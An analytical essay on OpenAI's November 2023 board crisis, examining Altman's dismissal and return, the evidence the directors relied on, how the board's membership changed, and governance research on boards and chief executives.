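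Zilis had a similar worry about Helion, a nuclear energy company that OpenAI was considering as a supplier. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in the same live blog that Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, which did not yet have a product. Altman said he stayed out of decisions on deals he had an interest in. That is the usual safeguard, but the other directors then need someone else to tell them whether the deal is good.

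In another entry in the live blog, Field and Lopatto (2026) describe the Startup Fund as the main reason for Altman's dismissal. But Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", according to Newsday, and her own words are better evidence.

### Why a strict board may hear less

In Aghion and Tirole's model, managers may tell a board less when it has the right to overrule them. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira add that directors advise the chief executive as well. The more he tells them, the better their advice, but the more easily they can block plans he likes. Shareholders may therefore sometimes be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

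Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive gains 10 from the directors' good advice on a plan and loses 30 if they veto it. They can do neither unless he tells them about the plan, and he gains by telling them only if the chance of a veto is below one in three. He will therefore tell a friendly board that blocks one plan in five but not a strict board that would block half, so the strict board blocks no plans.

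The strict board can change this by punishing concealment. If the chief executive tells it about the plan, he loses 15 on average (half of 30) and gains 10 from advice, for a net loss of 5. If silence carries a one-in-four chance of losing a job worth 100 to him, his expected loss from silence is 25, so he should tell the board. But if he expects his staff and suppliers to get him reinstated nine times out of ten, that expected loss falls to 2.5, and he is better off saying nothing. A board whose dismissals are likely to be reversed may therefore also learn less about what it is supposed to oversee.

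Adams and Ferreira's argument for friendly boards is weaker for a charity like OpenAI's. Its directors' main job was to keep the company to its mission, and a board that hears about every plan but rarely blocks one might not do that.

### A case built on screenshots

McCauley testified that by the autumn of 2023 the outside directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (quoted in The Mendocino Voice, 2026), so they needed evidence from someone else. Sutskever had already told them about his concerns, and one director, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

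Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

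Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Screenshots of Altman's own messages are useful evidence whoever supplies them, but the supplier chooses which messages the directors see. Other parts of the memo were hearsay. For example, Sutskever wrote that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its president for similar behaviour, which Altman denies. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

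Sutskever also did not speak to several other people named in the memo, including Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported to Murati, and Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had suggested that the directors talk to two senior colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but did not know whether they had. As far as he knew, nobody on the board spoke to Peter Welinder, whom he had listed as a witness. Toner confirmed that the directors did not ask Altman or Brockman for their side or look at their personnel files. Sutskever said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

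The directors had reason to be secretive because they needed all four votes, so Altman had to change only one person's mind. If each interview had a 10 percent chance of getting back to him, speaking to all six colleagues would have carried a 47 percent chance of alerting him, and speaking only to Kwon and Lightcap a 19 percent chance. Those two could have confirmed or corrected two of the most damaging claims, so the directors probably should have taken the smaller risk. Instead, they relied heavily on one executive who reported to Altman and whose support they would soon need.

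### Murati's three roles

The directors chose Murati as interim chief executive but told her only the evening before they dismissed Altman. They seem to have assumed that someone with serious complaints about Altman would help replace him. But Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to stay.

Her notes from the time support this. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints and apparently gave it to Altman. She objected to "constant panic" over projects and people, and asked him to bring concerns to her directly so that she did not hear about them from others. The complaints suggest she wanted him to change, but a year later some of her material was in a memo whose author wanted him dismissed.

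Once she became interim chief executive, Murati pressed the directors for fuller reasons. According to Toner's testimony in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Murati did not want to continue in the role unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling the staff that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner is probably right that many employees would have listened to Murati. But the directors announced the dismissal without first getting her agreement to defend it.

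While serving as the board's chief executive, Murati told Altman, whom the board had dismissed, what it was planning. The two exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that the directors did not want him at their meeting, wanted a new chief executive in place that night, and did not care whether everyone quit. When he asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, she said yes. She was also the first person to sign the staff letter demanding his return.

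Murati's explanation was that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. She did not withdraw her criticisms of Altman, and testified that the problems continued after he returned. She could believe that Altman had misled her and still prefer his return to the company's collapse.

The directors had nobody else inside OpenAI to turn to. Shear, who replaced Murati, came from outside. That weekend they also discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former head of research at OpenAI, might have taken over. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Toner testified that it was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. The board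 had to consider handing the company to a competitor within two days of dismissing the chief executive, which shows that it had not prepared a successor.

### Who knew whom

The outside directors could not easily step in themselves. Sutskever had not often dealt with Toner in 2023 before they discussed Altman, and he saw McCauley at the offices about as often as the board met. Altman and Brockman knew the staff and could call them. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

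Altman also had much closer ties to OpenAI's funders. He had got to know Silicon Valley's investors as president of Y Combinator, and in 2018 he began trying to persuade Microsoft to invest. The Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 describes these negotiations in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. After the 2019 deal, some members of Amodei's team at OpenAI thought that Microsoft had obtained more access to the technology than Altman had told them. Colleagues who don't take part in negotiating a deal usually have to rely on the negotiator's description of it.

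Altman's messages to Nadella show how close the two had become. In January 2023 Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman replied that OpenAI hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella said sooner was best. Less than two months earlier, Toner and McCauley had learned from strangers on Twitter that ChatGPT existed.

Nadella had much less to do with the charity. Lopatto (2026), covering his testimony for the live blog, observed that he knew very little about it. When the charity's directors dismissed Altman, Nadella had known Altman for years but had barely dealt with the directors. He would have needed a strong reason to take their side, and he testified that he never got a clear explanation.

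### The person who raises the money

OpenAI had depended on one person for money before. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017. Altman testified that OpenAI raised just under $50 million the following year, towards a goal of $100 million, and had since raised about $175 billion. In May 2026 Bret Taylor, the board's chair, described it as "decidedly not profitable", so it still needed more. The four directors who dismissed Altman could not easily have done without investors. OpenAI's lawyers used testimony from one of them, McCauley, to show that its leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

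A lab that depends on investment must raise money repeatedly, and a new chief executive could fail at any round. To apply the earlier condition for a worthwhile dismissal, suppose the lab is worth 60 to the mission under its present chief executive and would be worth 100 under a new one if it stayed intact. Suppose also that it would keep 90 percent of its capability after the dismissal, that its compute is secure, and that a successor has an 80 percent chance of completing each funding round. If the lab needs one more round, dismissal is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, so the directors should dismiss the chief executive. If it needs two, dismissal is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 57.6, so they should not. This overstates the difference, because a successor who completes the first round will probably find the second easier, but a profitable lab would not have the problem.

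Nvidia, the chipmaker, is a useful contrast. According to 中国企业家杂志, its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after 33 years, and the finance chief took over while the board looked for a successor. Customers and staff may worry about the change, but Nvidia is very profitable, so its next chief executive will not need to raise money to keep it open.

The law professors Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel study this kind of power in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023). They use "superstar CEOs" for chief executives whom directors and investors believe to be uniquely valuable to their companies. These executives can dominate a company without owning a controlling stake. Even directors with no personal ties to them may defer to them, because they fear that losing the chief executive would hurt the company. But this power depends on that belief, so it can disappear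 if the company does badly or investors change their minds.

These beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If investors think only Altman can raise the next round, they will hesitate to fund a successor, and the successor's failure to raise money will seem to prove them right. A board has no low-risk way to test this, since the only conclusive test is to replace him.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's funding depended on more than Altman. In 2019 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, objected to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. He had not been impressed by OpenAI's game-playing AI or by its robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. He wanted an AI that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions, so researchers set out to win him over by training a larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. Nadella testified that he and Scott decided to invest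 because they thought OpenAI's research on language models was more promising than the alternatives. A different chief executive with the same researchers might therefore have raised a great deal of money too. In November 2023, however, the researchers were threatening to leave with Altman, so the directors could not count on keeping them if they removed him.

### Altman's defence

Part-time directors always rely on managers for most of what they know about the organisation. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, told the jury that a board oversees an organisation's managers but does not manage the organisation itself. No board could review every product test, and in 2022 Altman could reasonably have seen ChatGPT as one more demonstration of existing technology.

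That is a fair answer to complaints about what Altman left out, at least for ChatGPT, but not to the complaint that he told the directors something untrue about safety approvals. He might have made an honest mistake, but directors who rely on management need its statements about safety to be correct or promptly corrected. Schizer said that a board could not accept a chief executive misleading colleagues about a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers had the facts right, and the jury never ruled on those facts.

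Altman told the court that he regretted what he called misunderstandings with the board. Quartz (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman first said "I believe so" and then changed his answer to yes. He also complained that the directors gave him almost no explanation when they dismissed him.

Taylor testified that Altman "has done a great job as CEO", according to the news site The Slop. Taylor has worked with Altman since the crisis and has seen far more of his recent work than the former directors have. But Taylor was also a witness for OpenAI in a case that could have cost it billions of dollars, and directors who hear mainly from a chief executive may not know what he has left out. Toner and McCauley discovered the unapproved features and the India test only because one of them asked for documents and an employee spoke to the other.

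## How chief executives influence who oversees them

Bret Taylor chairs the OpenAI board, which can dismiss Altman. Taylor joined in November 2023 under a deal that Altman helped negotiate, and he praised Altman at the trial. A chief executive who helps choose directors may never need to defy them, because the people most likely to object may have left the board or never joined it.

### Why a self-electing board is open to influence

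Shareholders in a listed company can vote against a director they think is too close to management. At OpenAI's charity, only the sitting directors could choose a new one, and Altman was one of them. (Anthropic's trustees also choose their own successors, but none of them runs the company.)

A chief executive on such a board can propose candidates, and has probably met more of them than the part-time directors have. They can also block other people's candidates, which takes only half the votes, and press a director to resign. If they leave seats empty, that changes how many votes make a majority.

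If a board with nine seats has six directors, split three against three, neither side can elect anyone. If one director then resigns, the other side leads by three votes to two and can fill all four vacancies, which gives it a majority of seven to two.

The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modelled bargaining between boards and chief executives in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), in which a board starts out unsure how able its chief executive is and learns from the company's results. Good results make the chief executive harder to replace, and therefore better able to bargain for higher pay or for directors who will monitor less closely. The model predicts that boards become less independent the longer a successful chief executive stays, and more independent after bad results.

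Suppose a board values its chief executive's work at 100 and the best available successor's at 70. He can ask for concessions worth up to 30 before the board would be better off replacing him. If a hit product raises the value of his work to 150 and the successor's stays at 70, he can ask for up to 80. Altman owned no equity in OpenAI, so the board's membership may have mattered more to him than to a chief executive bargaining for shares.

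ChatGPT made Altman much harder to replace in 2023, but by November he had fewer allies on the board than in January.

### From nine directors to six

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. The 2016 bylaws allowed only seven, so the directors had presumably raised the limit by then. Three members left during the year. According to The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), they were Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board; Shivon Zilis; and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

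The trial produced some evidence of Altman's part in Zilis's departure. In 2022 her colleagues learned that Musk was the father of her twins. Brockman testified that some directors wanted her gone, but she stayed because he, Altman and Sutskever trusted her (Lopatto, 2026). Altman testified that he kept her partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk, and that it was "a close call for me personally" (Lopatto and Field, 2026). In February 2023, as Musk's plans for a rival AI company were becoming widely known, Altman phoned Zilis to tell her she had to leave, and she resigned the next month.

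Altman had good reasons to want her to leave, since a director so close to a competitor has an obvious conflict of interest. But he also valued her advice, and she sent him a supportive text on the day he was dismissed, so he may have lost an ally when she left. Still, he seems to have had a large say both in her staying on the board and in her leaving it, even though her job was to oversee him.

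The departures made Altman's dismissal possible. The four directors who voted against him were a majority of the six-member board, but on the earlier board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote, from Brockman, Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. Sutskever had been waiting for such a change. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that removing Altman "didn't seem feasible" until "a sequence of rapid departures" changed the majority, though he could not remember exactly who had left.

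The remaining six directors could not agree on replacements. They vetted four candidates for one of the seats and rejected them all, and the stalemate hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from the other directors, according to The New York Times.

Altman would have survived the vote if allies had filled two of the empty seats, because his four opponents would have needed a fifth vote on a board of eight. One ally would not have been enough, since four votes are still a majority on a board of seven. Altman probably did not know that Sutskever had turned against him. If he counted Sutskever as a supporter, he would have seen a board split three against three, where one appointment could give either side a majority. The outside directors had the same reason to be careful about appointments, so both sides may have preferred an empty seat to the other side's candidate.

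### The attempt to remove Helen Toner

In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors published a paper, *Decoding Intentions*, through her research centre at Georgetown University. It praised Anthropic for delaying a product and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have encouraged. Altman phoned Toner to complain, and she offered to write an apology to the board, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*.

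Altman then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper could do damage while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

Altman had reason to object to what Toner had published. Directors rarely criticise their own organisation in public while praising its main competitor, and Sutskever thought what she had done was "not far from obviously inappropriate". Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and testified that he supported the idea "at least at one point". But directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and Altman was disciplining a director for her published work.

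Altman also lobbied other directors. He told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). When the directors asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's memory of the conversations.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar allegation from the New Yorker, but the three publications may have relied on the same unnamed people. Better support comes from Bloomberg, which reported that during the talks about his return, Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for a director's removal. If the report is right, he conceded the main point. The directors did not want the apology because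 it could have made this incident look like the only reason for his dismissal.

The voting rules help explain why McCauley's opinion mattered. Removing Toner took four of the six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three, so they needed one of the outside directors, unless Toner agreed to resign.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after the crisis ended, argued that Toner's paper was a pretext. Without her, Altman would have had a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing like-minded directors. Gwern thought both sides understood this and had failed to fill the empty seats for that reason.

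Gwern's arithmetic works only if Sutskever sided with Altman. If Toner had left, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had three of the five votes, enough to dismiss Altman. The published evidence does not show that Altman was thinking about future appointments, and his anger at the paper is enough to explain why he wanted Toner gone. Whatever he intended, her removal would have given Sutskever the deciding vote on every appointment, and Altman had reason to think he could rely on Sutskever.

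The campaign led some directors to conclude that Altman was trying to set them against one another, and within weeks they voted to dismiss him.

### Negotiating a new board

By Saturday 18 November the directors were considering taking Altman back, but wanted new board members who could control him. Both sides quickly accepted Taylor. On Sunday Altman's camp suggested Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, and Diane Greene, a founder of the software company VMware and former head of Google's cloud business. The directors did not agree. They also argued with Altman over whether he should get his board seat back and whether a law firm should investigate him.

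On Tuesday 21 November Altman discussed board candidates by text message with Nadella and Scott, and later with Smith. The court first released the thread without the names of the candidates who were not chosen. A fuller version came out when Nadella testified in May 2026, and GeekWire published the names.

| Candidate | Background | Response from Microsoft's executives |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former head of Google Cloud | Nadella said no; Scott said "strong, strong no" |
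| Bing Gordon | Venture capitalist and longtime Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great"; Nadella liked the message |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella suggested her |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television executive and Netflix director | Smith called her "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
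| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith suggested her; Scott found her "very reasonable" |
| Larry Summers | Former US treasury secretary | Smith thought him "too risky" |

Scott also listed current or former executives of Coinbase, Eventbrite and LinkedIn, among others, and a co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He jokingly offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, and Nadella responded with a thumbs down.

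Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. OpenAI's own directors might have had similar doubts, since Google was a direct rival and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. But Nadella was protecting Microsoft's interests, and he had no duty to put the charity's mission first.

When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This was a reasonable thing for an investor to want after a weekend in which OpenAI nearly collapsed. But the previous directors had dismissed Altman because they did not trust what he told them, and experience running large companies would not necessarily make their successors harder to mislead.

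At first Altman told the Microsoft executives to expect a board of five. Nadella asked whether the board would still be Summers, one other person and "you three", which suggests that Altman still hoped to be on it. Later that day Altman proposed a board of just Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director.

Smith objected that Summers would be deciding Altman's future and was "so mercurial". Altman wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the others could live with the arrangement. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

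The outgoing directors lost quickly but still won concessions. D'Angelo had suggested Summers, and they had pushed to keep D'Angelo, partly so that someone on the board would remember what had happened. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the choice of Summers persuaded Altman to give up his demand for a seat and accept an independent investigation. The outgoing directors could demand these concessions because only they could appoint their successors.

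### How much say did Microsoft have?

Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had influence over the charity's board without any formal role in it. Nadella replied that OpenAI's insiders had asked for his advice and that the board could ignore it. He answered "None" when asked what Microsoft could do if the board ignored it, according to The American Bazaar.

Microsoft's suggestions had little immediate effect. None of the 14 people it proposed joined the board that November, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts about him.

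The effect of Microsoft's objections is harder to judge. Altman's side proposed Greene on Sunday, Microsoft rejected her on Tuesday, and she did not get a seat. But the directors had failed to agree on her before Microsoft gave its opinion, so they might have turned her down anyway.

Altman had no vote on the new directors, but he had a large say in choosing the people who would oversee him, because the existing directors needed his consent to end the crisis. He was in turn asking for Microsoft's consent. Nadella was right that the directors owed him nothing, but if Altman dropped a candidate because Nadella disliked her, the directors never had the chance to ignore Nadella's advice.

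### Altman's return to the board

Altman stayed off the board for less than four months. In March 2024, after the investigation ended, the three directors elected four more, including Altman and Desmond-Hellmann. She was the only one of Microsoft's 14 suggestions to become a director. Her appointment is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because she had led one of the world's largest charities and was an obvious candidate anyway.

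Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board within weeks of the crisis (Fortune, 2024). An observer can attend meetings, so Microsoft would have been less likely to learn of another dismissal only minutes before the public did. Microsoft gave up the role in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI.

Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. By May 2026 the charity had eight directors:

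- Bret Taylor, the chair;
- Adam D'Angelo;
- Sue Desmond-Hellmann;
- Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee;
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general;
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor;
- Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Corporation of America;
- Sam Altman.

All of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News. In July OpenAI added the two bank chief executives. Altman is therefore a director of both the charity and the company it controls, and the chief executive they oversee. When Musk's lawyer asked if he would ever fire himself, Altman said, "I have no current plans to do so."

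### What studies of listed companies found

In *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* (1999), Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack compared how large American companies chose directors. They treated a chief executive as involved if he sat on the nominating committee or if the company had none. Companies with involved chief executives appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Their share prices also responded less favourably to the appointment of independent directors than other companies' did, perhaps because investors doubted that the new directors would oversee management strictly.

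*Co-opted Boards* (2014), by Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, measures the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. At American listed companies where this share was higher, boards were less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance, and they paid him more. Directors with no business ties to a company can still feel loyal to the chief executive who brought them in. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive seemed to be the most effective overseers.

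Altman became chief executive of OpenAI in 2019. In November 2023, one of the other five directors had joined the board after he took the job. In May 2026, six of the other seven had, and D'Angelo was the exception.

These figures probably overstate how far Altman has shaped the board. The directors who dismissed Altman approved Taylor, and later directors may have joined without much help from Altman. The measure would also have been misleading in 2023. Toner, the only director who had joined while Altman was chief executive, voted to dismiss him. Brockman, who had been there from the beginning, resigned in protest.

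The two studies have limits. Boards that trust a chief executive may let him help choose directors, so his involvement could be a result of their deference as well as a cause. The researchers also judged oversight partly by whether boards dismissed chief executives for poor performance, which may be a poor test of a charity's board. Its directors could be strict about safety and still keep a chief executive whose company was doing well, or they could dismiss him in a very profitable year. OpenAI's directors might one day have to dismiss theirs in such a year.

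Some differences between charities and listed companies should make a charity's directors more independent. OpenAI's directors were unpaid in 2023, so they had no fees to lose by opposing Altman, and no shareholders could replace them for putting the mission ahead of profit. But a listed company's shareholders can also remove directors who have become too close to the chief executive, and a bidder who thinks the company is badly run can buy it and replace the whole board. If a self-electing charity board becomes too friendly with its chief executive, its members can keep choosing similar successors, and only a regulator or a court can stop them.

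## Public explanation and legitimacy in a dispute over control

OpenAI's staff, executives and business partners had only days to decide whether to treat Altman's dismissal as final, while a court can take years to decide who has the right to run an organisation. The only trial to examine the dismissal took place two and a half years later and ended without a ruling on it. The directors therefore needed people to go along with their decision without a court order, and that depended partly on how they explained it.

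### Legal validity, fair procedure and persuasive reasons

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defines legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of its society. An organisation has what he calls pragmatic legitimacy with people who benefit from its actions, and moral legitimacy with people who think it does the right thing in the right way. It has cognitive legitimacy if people find its actions understandable or take them for granted.

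In most companies, employees take it for granted that the board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors could rely on this less because they represented no shareholders, the outside directors had little contact with staff, and the dismissal put a large sale of employees' shares at risk. Few employees had a selfish reason to accept the dismissal, so the directors needed to convince them that it was right.

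A legally valid decision can still fail to convince people. Validity depends on votes, notice and bylaws, while fair procedure depends partly on whether the directors investigated properly and heard the other side. People who accept that a drastic decision was valid and fairly made may still find the reasons for it too weak.

A trusted procedure can partly make up for missing reasons. Juries do not explain their verdicts, but most people accept them because both sides have argued their case in open court. OpenAI's directors also gave little explanation when they removed Altman, but they had not heard his side first.

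### The directors' statement and their silence

On 17 November the directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Harrison Dupré quotes them. They said they had reached this conclusion after a deliberative review and had lost confidence in him. The accusation was serious but too vague for staff to check, since it could have meant anything from concealing a crime to forgetting to send some emails.

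According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being fired and that the news would be public very soon. Altman quickly lost access to his company email and devices. Lopatto and Field reported from the trial that Altman later testified he had warned that an announcement by blog post would cause chaos. Brockman wrote publicly the same day that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" and "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". Employees could infer from this that the directors had not explained their decision even to Altman, whom they were accusing.

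People who asked the directors in private learned little more. Murati had to press them for fuller reasons even though she was their interim chief executive, and Nadella never got a clear explanation. According to Courthouse News, he also thought a director should have contacted him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

The directors had practical reasons to say little. Giving specific examples could have exposed Murati as the main source for Sutskever's memo. If Altman had then publicly disproved one of the memo's second-hand claims, people might have stopped believing the rest.

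In her first public account of the crisis, Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic involving legal risk (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam*). The law professors who looked at the investors' threatened lawsuit thought it would be hard to win, so the legal danger may have been smaller than it seemed to the directors that weekend.

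Silence also hurt the directors, because staff could treat it as a sign that their evidence was weak. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the directors have strong evidence, and that they would publish strong evidence half the time but never publish weak evidence. If the directors publish nothing, the employee should lower the 20 percent to about 11 percent. If the employee knew that legal and confidentiality concerns would keep strong evidence private nine times out of ten, the figure would fall only to about 18 percent.

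These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the directors could have limited the damage by telling staff why they could not say more. Even that carried a risk, since any mention of a confidential source would have led people to guess who it was, and few executives knew enough to be the source.

### The explanations other people supplied

Other people soon offered their own explanations. The directors heard that Altman and Brockman had told employees about "an evil coup". If so, the phrase would have been effective, because it implied that the directors had seized power, although they had used a right the bylaws gave them, and it would have turned attention from Altman's conduct to the directors'.

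OpenAI's management gave a milder explanation. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that Altman's dismissal did not result from "malfeasance" or from anything related to the company's finances, business, safety or security. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, according to an Axios report quoted in *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023). The memo ruled out the most alarming interpretations of the directors' statement but made the dismissal look like an overreaction.

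Journalists offered other explanations for Sam Altman's removal. Kara Swisher's sources described Sutskever's growing tension with Altman and Greg Brockman over "role and influence". Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, described a dispute over how fast OpenAI should commercialise its technology.

The lack of reasons did not always help Altman, because it left room for suspicion. Days after his return, *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Musk was asking what had frightened Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman.

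### Kevin Scott's email

Microsoft also had to explain the dismissal, at least internally. At 7:31 a.m. on Sunday 19 November, Scott sent its communications chief, Frank Shaw, a timeline and "our best understanding of what was going on", copying in Nadella, Smith and Hood. The email became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces it in full.

Scott thought the crisis had begun with Sutskever, who was "increasingly at odds" with Altman, partly over computing resources. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were taking chips and staff that the researchers wanted for training new models. Scott considered this tension normal and thought Altman was handling it in the only reasonable way, by trying to get more compute for everyone.

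The other was Altman's promotion of Jakub Pachocki, who had worked under Sutskever and was now making the research breakthroughs Sutskever had sought for years. Scott believed Sutskever had taken this very hard. In a normal company, he wrote, an employee who disliked such decisions would have to accept them or quit, but Sutskever could take his complaints to a board he sat on.

Scott thought the outside directors were easy to persuade because they had little experience of running things. He described two of them as "effective altruism folks", members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In his view, they would have liked unlimited money to build AGI-like systems to study but not use.

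Scott's explanation does not include the only reason the directors had given publicly, Altman's lack of candour. He may have thought it was a pretext, or he may not have known what it referred to. Murati had phoned him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors spoke to Altman, slightly more warning than press reports suggested, but Scott does not mention hearing from any of the directors who made the decision.

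Sutskever's testimony partly supports Scott. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a lawyer reads from a section of his memo about Pachocki, in which Sutskever accuses Altman of lying, undermining him and setting the two researchers against each other. Sutskever explained that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Wounded pride could have made Sutskever quicker to see dishonesty, but he could still have been right about it.

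Scott's theory is less convincing about the other three votes. Toner and McCauley had independently found gaps in what Altman told the board about safety reviews, so they had reasons to distrust him that did not depend on Sutskever's feelings about a promotion.

The email was private, so it could not have influenced OpenAI's staff at the time, but it is good evidence of what Microsoft's leaders believed on the day they offered Altman a job. They thought an inexperienced board had mishandled a personal quarrel, which gave them little reason to hesitate. Nadella still spoke of possible "jealousies" when he testified in 2026.

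Scott's explanation reached a wider audience after the email came out. Internal Tech Emails (2026) published part of it in *The fate of civilization is at stake*, under a headline about why the board "really" fired Altman. *Why Sam Altman was fired* called it "the clearest account yet". It is clear, but Scott was an outsider with a large commercial interest in Altman's success, and he wrote it less than two days after the dismissal.

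### The WilmerHale review

The deal for Altman's return included an independent review. Lessin, in *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?*, described it as a review of the old board's allegations. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The committee's members were Taylor and Summers, whom Altman had accepted as directors in the negotiations.

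WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released the committee's summary, which was a few hundred words long, along with the news that Altman was rejoining the board. The table compares the main findings with what witnesses later said under oath.

| Published finding, March 2024 | Later testimony |
|---|---|
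| A "breakdown in trust" between the board and Altman led to the dismissal | McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and "repeated crisis events" |
| The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security | Toner and Murati described false statements by Altman about safety reviews |
| The directors did not expect to destabilise the company | Sutskever had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way" |
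| The directors made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond | Toner confirmed that they did not ask for his side |

The finding about safety and the testimony can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The directors might have thought GPT-4 was safe enough and still objected to Altman misreporting which features the safety board had approved. In that case, their concern was his honesty, including about safety reviews. But someone who read only the summary would not have learned that safety reviews were part of the dispute.

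WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors had given their real reason. This does not settle whether Altman had misled them, and the committee did not publish the firm's view on any particular allegation.

WilmerHale's final judgement was similarly cautious. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring it, and boards rarely have no choice. The old directors could therefore say that the review upheld their right to dismiss Altman, and the new ones could say that it supported their decision to keep him.

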